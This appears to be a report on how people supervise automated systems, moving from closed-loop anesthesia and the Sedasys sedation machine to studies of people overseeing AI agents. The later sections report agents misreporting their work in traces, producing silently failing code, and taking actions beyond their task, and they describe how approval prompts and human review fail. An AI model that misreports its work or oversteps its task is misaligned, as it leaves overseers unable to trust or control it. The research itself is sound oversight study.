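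Reported harm is probably rare mainly because crises are rare. If one anesthetic in 10,000 (an invented figure) led to a crisis as difficult as these, and 30% of those went badly, only three patients in 100,000 would be affected. A missed step or late treatment also doesn't always injure the patient. If some failures go unreported, harm is more common than it appears.

A good safety record is therefore compatible with mediocre rescue. It may mean only that people seldom have to attempt one.

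### What happens when the steps are multiplied

A rescue can fail either because nobody notices the problem or because someone notices it and handles it badly. Loeb's residents noticed 84% of abnormal values within five minutes, and Weinger's anesthesiologists handled 70% of crises adequately. If these were the chances of success at each stage, the share of patients rescued would be:

**0.84 × 0.70 = 0.59, or 59%**

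These figures do not estimate how often rescue succeeds in anesthesia. The 84% comes from residents watching for an artificial number, without the other signs of a real emergency. The 70% comes from board-certified anesthesiologists in four crises that were harder than most real problems, and it measures whether they met a professional standard, not whether a patient would have survived.

The multiplication also assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. If the problems people miss are the same ones they would have mishandled, the result rises to 70%. If the failures never overlap, it falls to 54%. Neither study can show which is closer, but a busy professional with a very sick patient may well be worse at both noticing problems and handling them.

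The calculation helps show how much a safety measure can achieve if it improves only one step. If people noticed every crisis but handled them no better, the rescue rate in this example would rise from 59% to 70%. If noticing stayed the same but a second anesthesiologist raised the share of crises handled adequately to 80%, as in Weinger's study, the rescue rate would rise to 67%. Both changes together would raise it to 80%.

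## What changes when a machine does the routine work

In nearly all the studies so far, the anesthesia professionals chose the doses themselves, so they knew roughly what the patient had received and why. In closed-loop anesthesia, a computer instead measures the patient's response and adjusts the dose. This is the closest anesthesia comes to having a human supervise an autonomous system, so it is a good test of Bainbridge's prediction that supervisors lose the awareness and skill they need to take over.

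### How a closed loop sets the dose

*The Future of Anesthesia* (Cole, Cannesson and Warner, 2025) describes a loop with three parts: an input such as the brain's electrical activity, a controller that runs an algorithm, and an output such as the dose of propofol, a common intravenous anesthetic.

In the most widely studied version, a sensor on the forehead picks up brain waves. A monitor converts them into the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that falls as the patient becomes more deeply unconscious. Values from 40 to 60 are normally adequate for surgery. The controller compares the reading with a target, usually 50, and adjusts how much propofol a pump delivers. The drug changes the patient's brain activity, which changes the reading, and the cycle repeats.

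A very simple controller, invented here for illustration, could update the dose once a minute with this rule:

**new rate = old rate × [1 + 0.01 × (BIS − 50)]**

If the BIS is 60, the controller raises the rate by 10%. If it is 45, the controller lowers the rate by 5%.

This rule would work badly because of delays. The monitor takes time to average the brain waves, and propofol takes time to reach the brain. A controller that didn't account for these delays would keep raising the dose before the first increase had taken effect, and the patient would end up too deeply anesthetized. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a better controller, called CLADS, which accounts for both delays, the time since the infusion began, and the distance from the target.

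### How a closed loop fails

The most worrying failure is a wrong reading that looks plausible. Movement, electrical surgical tools and some other drugs can all disturb a brain-wave monitor, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*. Suppose the true BIS is 45, but interference holds the reading at 70. The simple controller would raise the dose by 20% every minute, reaching about two and a half times the original rate after five minutes.

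The same number could mislead a person dosing by hand. But that person would probably also consider the blood pressure and what the surgeon was doing, while the controller may use only one measurement. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify this kind of difference between their device and ordinary care.

Other failures start in the connections or the pump. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of machines that control blood pressure, warns that poor communication between monitor, controller and pump can cancel the benefit of good sensors and algorithms. It adds that frequent small adjustments by the controller are more precise but more sensitive to brief interference, while larger, less frequent ones may come too late when the patient is deteriorating quickly.

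A control loop can also hide a problem by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned. The FDA guidance notes that an alarm on the reading the loop controls may then never sound.

| What goes wrong | What the loop does | What the supervisor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| BIS reads too high | Gives more propofol | Rising dose, perhaps falling blood pressure |
| BIS reads too low | Gives less propofol | Falling dose; a paralyzed patient may wake without moving |
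| Pump delivers less than the controller orders | Orders a higher rate | Rising ordered dose with little effect |
| Patient bleeds while a loop supports the blood pressure | Gives more of the blood pressure drug | Normal pressure, rising dose |

In all four cases, the dose is a better clue than the reading the loop controls. A supervisor who checks only whether the BIS or blood pressure is on target could miss them all. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much drug they are giving and have given, and warn the user when the dose stays at its limit longer than expected without bringing the reading to its target.

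### Closed loops compared with manual dosing

Trials usually judge a loop by how close it keeps the reading to the target. For each reading, researchers calculate a performance error:

**performance error = (reading − target) ÷ target × 100%**

The median of these errors shows whether the patient was generally too deep or too light. The median absolute error ignores the sign and shows the typical distance from the target. With a target of 50, a median absolute error of 10% means the reading was typically 5 points away.

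*Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (2025), a review, collects these results from several studies:

| | Automated control | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Time with BIS in the target range | 75–89% | 56–60% |
| Median performance error | −1.1% | −10.7% |
| Median absolute performance error | 9.1% | 15.7% |
| Manual interventions per case | 8 | 22 |

Clinicians dosing by hand tended to keep patients more deeply anesthetized than they intended. The machines had almost no such bias. With a target of 50, their typical error was about 4.5 BIS points, compared with 8 for clinicians.

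In most randomized trials, automatic control of propofol has managed anesthetic depth better than manual control. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, assigned 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals to automatic or manual adjustment of the drug. Automatic adjustment had the better global score, which adds the typical error to its variability and divides the sum by the share of time in range, so lower is better. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a trial with 119 children aged one to six, automatic adjustment also kept depth in range for more of the time, and the children spent less time too lightly anesthetized.

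Automating a different drug does not necessarily help. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a trial during burn surgery in which a computer adjusted remifentanil, a strong painkiller, using a monitor meant to detect the body's response to pain. BIS was on target only 37% of the time with the automatic system and 43% with standard care, a difference that could easily be chance. Patients in both groups were too deeply anesthetized about half the time. A machine can control its own variable well while another part of the anesthetic remains off target, so this result doesn't count against propofol loops.

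Recent systems control several drugs at once. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a randomized trial with 79 fairly healthy patients, a commercial robotic system adjusted propofol, remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium, and the researchers also tested automatic control of intravenous fluids. An anesthesia professional using both would have few routine adjustments left to make. However, *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues, 2026) still lists differences between patients, robustness, the choice of target and clinical use as open problems.

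There is fairly strong evidence that closed-loop systems control the depth of anesthesia better than people do, but much weaker evidence that they improve patients' health. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* reports complication rates of 17% with AI systems and 36% without them, but says that its comparative findings come from retrospective and partly prospective studies, in which the groups may have differed in other ways.

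Another limitation of these measures is that they use the same BIS reading that the controller is designed to keep on target. If that reading were wrong, the loop could score almost perfectly while giving the patient the wrong dose. Good average control is therefore a poor guide to how the system behaves when its sensor fails, which is when it most needs a supervisor.

The drop from 22 manual interventions to 8 could help or harm a rescue. Cole and colleagues think that, in theory, automating repetitive tasks should leave clinicians more time to follow the patient's overall condition. A follower of Bainbridge would reply that clinicians followed the patient's condition partly by making the 14 adjustments they no longer make. The trials of control quality can't settle this, because they measure the machine's performance, not what the clinician knows.

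### Sedasys, a machine for sedation without an anesthesiologist

Closed-loop trials usually have an anesthesia professional in the room, but Sedasys, a machine from a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, was meant to let other staff give propofol. It sedated patients for colonoscopy and for examinations of the stomach through the mouth, and they were supposed to remain responsive and breathe for themselves.

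The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine gave a starting dose over three minutes before continuing at that rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was responsive by vibrating a handset and asking the patient aloud to squeeze it.

The machine reacted to danger before anyone else had to:

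- Below 96% oxygen saturation, it raised the flow of extra oxygen.
- At 92%, it sounded a caution alarm and paused the propofol. When the reading recovered, it restarted at a lower rate.
- When oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, it sounded a warning alarm and stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it.

The system did not stop propofol for low blood pressure or a slow heart rate, because these can have causes that less propofol won't fix. The clinician had to diagnose the cause.

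The machine could lower the dose by itself, but only a clinician could raise it. This made its automatic actions fairly safe, since a sedated patient who gets no more propofol usually wakes within minutes. Cutting the dose automatically would be dangerous in major surgery, where a paralyzed patient might wake during the operation.

### What the Sedasys trial found

In 2007, eight US centers randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to standard sedation with midazolam and an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction.

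| | Colonoscopy: Sedasys | Colonoscopy: standard | Stomach examination: Sedasys | Stomach examination: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Breathing stopped for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time | 2.7 min | 6.3 min | 3.5 min | 7.0 min |

Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, but during colonoscopy those on Sedasys were much less likely to run low on oxygen. This is probably partly because the machine increased oxygen and paused the drug within seconds, before anyone had to notice a problem. But the groups also received different drugs, so the trial can't isolate the effect of automation.

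Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) also became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0%) in the other group. A difference this small could be due to chance, but it worried the FDA because propofol can stop a patient's breathing and the nurses were not trained in general anesthesia.

In 77% of the colonoscopies with Sedasys, the nurses and doctors gave at least one extra dose by pressing a button, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between doses but did not otherwise block them, even if the patient was unresponsive or low on oxygen. If an alarm was active, it gave a warning but still allowed the dose, so a human override can introduce a danger as well as remove one.

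### Approval, restrictions and withdrawal

An FDA advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for conditional approval in 2009, but the agency rejected the machine the following year, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* from AORN, an association of operating room nurses. The FDA approved it in 2013 with restrictions. The team had to include one person whose only job was to manage the sedation and watch the patient, and whose training included simulated rescues. An anesthesia professional also had to be on site and immediately available.

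The FDA was willing to drop the last requirement if two further studies went well. One would have followed 7,430 patients and counted how often an anesthesia professional had to step in. The other would have enrolled 866 patients and recorded whether staff responded to every low-oxygen alarm. The expected response rate was 100%, and a single confirmed failure could have kept the requirement in place.

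The alarm study would have been an unusually direct test of rescue, although even a perfect result would have left some doubt. In the 2007 trial, 7% of Sedasys patients had oxygen below 90% for more than 15 seconds. At that rate, about 60 of the patients in the new study would have had such an episode. If staff had responded to all 60, the true rate of missed responses could still have been as high as 5%. (Milder alarms at 92% would have added more cases and narrowed this range.)

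The study enrolled 51 patients before it ended, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. Perhaps four of them would have had a serious fall in oxygen. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, probably because the machine was going off the market.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. Gizmodo reported that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015. Sedation cost $150 to $200 with the machine and $2,000 with an anesthesia professional, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). But a hospital that had to keep an anesthesia professional on site would presumably have saved less than that difference.

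The American Society of Anesthesiologists had also campaigned against the machine. NSF, the US science funding agency, lists this opposition and the small number of permitted procedures among the causes of failure. According to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said it wanted to concentrate on other devices. There was a serious recall in 2015, but it concerned plastic parts that unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged.

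So Sedasys failed commercially before anyone knew whether its supervisors could rescue patients.

### What US regulators ask about takeover

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices, including those for anesthesia, ventilation and blood pressure. It is not binding, but it is much more detailed about human takeover than Article 14 of the European AI Act.

It asks manufacturers to plan a fallback mode, which a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its automatic control. If a sensor comes loose, for instance, the device might alert the user and keep giving the drug at a preset rate. This is sensible for general anesthesia, where stopping the drug may be as dangerous as giving too much. A preset rate also has an advantage over continuing at the last rate, which a faulty reading may already have pushed too high.

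The user then needs enough information to take over. The guidance recommends showing:

- why the device changed mode and how to fix the problem
- how much drug the patient has received
- the recent history of the vital signs

Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given manually during the interruption. Otherwise the controller might not account for a dose that is still taking effect.

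All of this could shorten T(diagnose). A clinician who sees "sensor disconnected" and a record of the last ten minutes does not have to reconstruct what happened. The FDA also tells designers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode requires. It names complacency, automation bias, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation as hazards.

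The guidance does not specify a takeover time in seconds, and a single figure would be hard to set for devices as different as insulin pumps and ventilators. Its larger weakness is that a fallback mode starts only when the device detects a fault. If the device does not detect that a BIS reading is false, it gives no alert, and the clinician has to discover the problem without help.

### The missing experiment

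No published experiment appears to have measured how often anesthesia professionals catch a closed loop that is failing silently, or how long they take. This is the main gap in the evidence from anesthesia. Researchers have compared closed loops with people many times, but a safety plan that relies on a supervisor depends on how well the two work together when the loop is wrong.

The research gap extends beyond closed-loop systems. Warner and colleagues argue that research on AI in anesthesia has studied how well models perform and how hospitals adopt them, but has largely neglected how clinicians decide what to do with an AI system's output during a case. They call for studies under real operating conditions and over repeated cases, since trust may change with experience.

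Simulations of two related situations suggest different things. When researchers staged emergencies caused by hacked medical devices, the clinicians did not recognize that a device was causing the patient's condition. But in a simulation of treatment decisions with AI advice, clinical teams would have rejected most of the unsafe recommendations. One likely reason for the difference is that clinicians can judge a recommendation before it is carried out, whereas a faulty device, much like a closed loop, has already acted, and clinicians see only the effects on the patient.

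*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that people rely more on decision support when it is highly accurate, which makes them less able to detect its errors. Showing people failures of the automation, teaching them about automation bias and prompting them to check have so far done little to prevent it. Some participants looked at information that showed the automation was wrong and still made the error. A clinician who opens the screen with a pump's dose history may therefore still miss an error.

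Driving research offers a model for the missing experiment. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* sorts failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing, then tests drivers across a wide range of these times, with and without an extra mental task. An anesthesia version could freeze a BIS reading in a simulator, vary how fast the dose drifts, and time how long participants take to respond. To be realistic, it would need many uneventful sessions first, so that participants stopped expecting a fault.

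### How quickly emergency skills fade

A supervisor who notices the failure must still be able to do the job by hand. Speakers at the 1992 panel that Edsall reported expected automation to reduce manual skill, and suggested giving operators regular manual tasks, real or simulated. *Autopilots in the Operating Room* (2020) also lists skill loss among the risks and recommends training clinicians to work with automated systems. Neither source measured skill loss in anesthesia professionals who use closed-loop systems. The best substitute for that evidence is research on emergency skills that people learn and then seldom use.

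Resuscitation skills fade quickly. *Evaluation of staff's retention of ACLS and BLS skills* (Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce, 2008) found that 63% of nurses passed a practical test of basic life support three months after a course, and 58% passed after a year. For advanced life support, which adds drugs, heart rhythms and electric shocks, only 30% passed after three months and 14% after a year. The nurses remembered the theory much better than they performed the skills. A systematic review by Yang and colleagues (2012) also found that advanced life support skills decline within six months to a year, and faster than knowledge. Schwid's residents fit this pattern, since those who had recently taken a resuscitation course did better in the simulated cardiac arrest.

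Skill in emergency airway access can last longer. When a patient can't breathe and nobody can place a tube through the mouth, the last resort is to cut or puncture the front of the neck. Boet and colleagues (2011) trained 38 practicing anesthesiologists in this procedure and retested them after either six or twelve months (*Complex procedural skills are retained for a minimum of 1 yr after a single high-fidelity simulation training session*). They were still faster and better than before the training, and those retested after a year did not do measurably worse than those retested after six months.

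The two results are compatible. The anesthesiologists were specialists who handled needles and airways every day, and they practiced one short procedure in a realistic crisis. Advanced life support is a longer sequence with more decisions, and many of the nurses would have had little chance to use it. The airway test also repeated a familiar emergency, so it is stronger evidence that people could still perform the procedure than that they would decide to use it in time.

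### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades, so they are the best available comparison for anesthesia professionals who have used closed-loop systems for years. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

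The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced flying by hand. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these thinking tasks. Staying engaged may preserve the skill, or less capable pilots may find it harder to stay engaged. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

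This only partly supports Bainbridge, who expected physical control to deteriorate too. It is still bad news for closed-loop anesthesia. An anesthesia professional would probably remember how to set a pump by hand, but would find it harder to recognize that the BIS reading was false and estimate how much propofol was already in the patient. Those tasks are much more like the ones the pilots did badly.

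### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raised the same concern about a perceptual skill, spotting polyps. The study examined four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for this task. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors were using it for some patients but not others.

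Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI use caused this, it took only about three months to weaken a skill that doctors had built over years. Critics had good reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients before and after its introduction may have differed. The centers also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

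The AI-assisted results support this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the rate before the AI was introduced. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain this lower rate. The patients or the workload may have changed.

Even if the drop is real, the doctors may not have lost any ability. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less carefully without one, and could perhaps recover the habit quickly. Retesting the same doctors after several weeks without AI would help distinguish lost ability from a lapsed habit. The result is the same either way for a patient whose doctor has to work without the AI that day.

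### What practice restores

Refresher training works, but how often people practice matters a great deal. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practice chest compressions and rescue breaths at different intervals. After a year, the share who performed excellently was:

| Practice interval | Excellent performance after a year |
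|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Only 26 people finished the monthly schedule, versus 46 to 48 in each other group, so the monthly figure may partly reflect who was willing to continue. Even so, a yearly course looks inadequate for resuscitation, but the anesthesiologists who learned emergency airway access kept most of their improvement for at least a year after one session.

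How often people need to practice therefore depends on the skill. A short procedure that resembles their daily work may need practice only once a year, while a long sequence that they never otherwise perform may need it every month or so. The pilots' results suggest that people who supervise closed loops should also practice working out what the patient needs without the machine's help and recognizing when one of its readings is false. Occasionally dosing by hand in an ordinary operation would exercise the first skill, but sensors seldom fail, so they have to practice the second in a simulator.

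## What happens when people supervise AI agents

Nobody seems to have tested whether anesthesia professionals catch a closed-loop system that fails silently, but researchers have begun running comparable experiments on people who supervise AI agents. Most of these experiments study review after the fact, and a few study approval in advance. There is much less evidence on live monitoring, the task closest to rescue in an operating room.

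### Programmers checking finished code

A silent failure is an error that produces no warning and passes the routine checks. To see how often people catch one, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code. The programmers could read, run or edit it, or question the agent, and they handed over the code when they were satisfied.

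The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it failed visibly, meaning that the automatic checks failed and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it failed silently, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong in an unusual case. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures (39%) for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement as 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a failure as when they had fixed one, so an overseer's confidence is a poor reason to trust the result.

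The 39% applies only to the errors the researchers chose, and the share that programmers fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. But the programmers were under less time pressure than a rescuer is. Those who missed errors often ran only generic checks that could not reveal them, and some misread evidence that something was wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent failure and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that looking for longer would have been enough. Participants also rated themselves as more thorough when they succeeded, so asking overseers how carefully they checked seems more useful than asking how sure they are. Eye tracking and heart rate did not reliably separate successes from misses, which suggests that it may be hard to detect an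 inattentive overseer with a sensor.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, these percentages are rough. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold up, they strengthen Bainbridge's concern, because people who delegate all their programming may gain experience with agents while losing the skill that helps them catch errors.

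### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it." The experiment suggests that such an effect may be brief. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent failures (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between.

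This result is uncertain because the 11 tasks came from only six people. Even if we treat the tasks as independent, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. The 9% is also suspiciously low. Programmers who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of silent failures, so if a visible failure only made people more careful for a while, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the drop.

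Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed all the programmers how their solutions had performed. The programmers then fixed 51% of silent failures, up from 28%. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. Still, the result gives modest support to proposals to plant errors in an agent's work and tell overseers which ones they missed.

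### Reading the agent's account of its work

Many agents produce a trace, a record of their steps that may include explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study had 12 participants and used a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

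Another participant ordered food through the agent. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The trace repeated the agent's mistake, so it was not an independent check.

The second study compared three types of summary of completed tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations, which are more informative, show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

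Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it suggests that rearranging an agent's account of its work can save the reviewer time without making the review much safer. In the Danish oximetry trial, by contrast, the new instrument gave staff information they had not had before.

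### Reviewers who approve more over time

Software projects often require a person to review each proposed change, known as a pull request. The reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. The reviews came from public projects over seven months in 2025.

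The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues think reflects a longer queue, not slower reading.

They consider three explanations:

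- Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good, and reasonably trusted it more.
- Reviewers had more work and resolved the backlog by approving.
- Reviewers got used to approving and stopped looking as closely.

Reviewers did not simply become more lenient. In an overlapping set of projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter, so length does not explain the rise. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approvals rose by similar amounts for most of the agents, so an improvement in one agent is unlikely to explain the whole change. But all the agents were updated that year and may all have improved.

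Yu and colleagues favor habit as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. However, comments do not measure inspection, which weakens this argument. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would find less to criticize, and would therefore comment less and approve more often.

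The study did not measure code quality, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more errors. The mammogram study could separate a change in willingness to flag a case from a loss of skill because its researchers knew which women had cancer. A similar study of code review would need data on which pull requests contained serious errors.

### Approving each action in advance

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. The user has no deadline for answering, but after too many prompts may stop paying attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals.

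Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which is more informative because it shows they are willing to disagree with the agent, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

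Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

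Loeb's residents missed 16% of the abnormal values on their monitors, while these testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The tasks are very different, since the residents knew what to look for and the testers did not. But the testers had unlimited time to decide and could stop the command with one click. The result supports Passi and Singh's doubts about relying on a pause button.

Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could cause real damage. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product change, which replaced most of the prompts with an automatic AI check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Part of the decline over a session could also come from differences between people, if those who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.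 Even so, the sample is large, and the catch rate is so low that developers could do four times as well and still miss nearly half of the dangerous commands.

### Prompts in plain language

People might do better if they understood what they were approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

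One group had to approve or refuse every action. Another wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask each time, or never do it.

| Action beyond the task | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by people whose own rule was to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
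| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People who were asked to approve every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a traveler may be glad to have the flight confirmed. Excluding the flight confirmation, they approved 32%. Approving a lounge pass is also a much smaller mistake than approving a command that wipes a disk.

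This group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, far better than Anthropic's testers did. Plain language may have helped, but the short session and the large number of actions worth refusing may have helped too, since people tend to miss signals less often when signals are common.

Writing rules in advance did not improve protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked about everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Perhaps setting rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control, but Yan's study can't confirm this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after the initial random assignment.

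A third group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had not already allowed. Seven of the ten went beyond the task, and people approved those seven 46% of the time. The rate was 40% among people who saw all 18 prompts. The difference is not reliable, but there is no sign that showing fewer prompts made people more careful. Both groups saw so few prompts that fatigue may not have had time to develop.

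### What developers report about their own care

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about permission prompts. Among the 107 who answered the detailed questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

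About 77% said they checked more closely when an action would write or delete files or give the agent extra privileges. This is a reasonable way to ration attention if people can tell which requests are risky. But people tend to overestimate their own diligence, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Reviewing the code can't make up for failing to check actions, because a command that deletes a database or copies a password may leave no trace in the finished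 program.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards.

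Developers also found supervision mentally demanding. Although 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding tasks included understanding code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files and sessions. These developers may have more in common with Loeb's residents, who noticed less when they were busy, than with Mackworth's bored volunteers.

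### Watching an agent as it works

The largest source of evidence on live supervision is usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic explains that new users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users supervise the agent as it works and step in when something goes wrong.

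That is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But not every interruption is a rescue. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. An AI model classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

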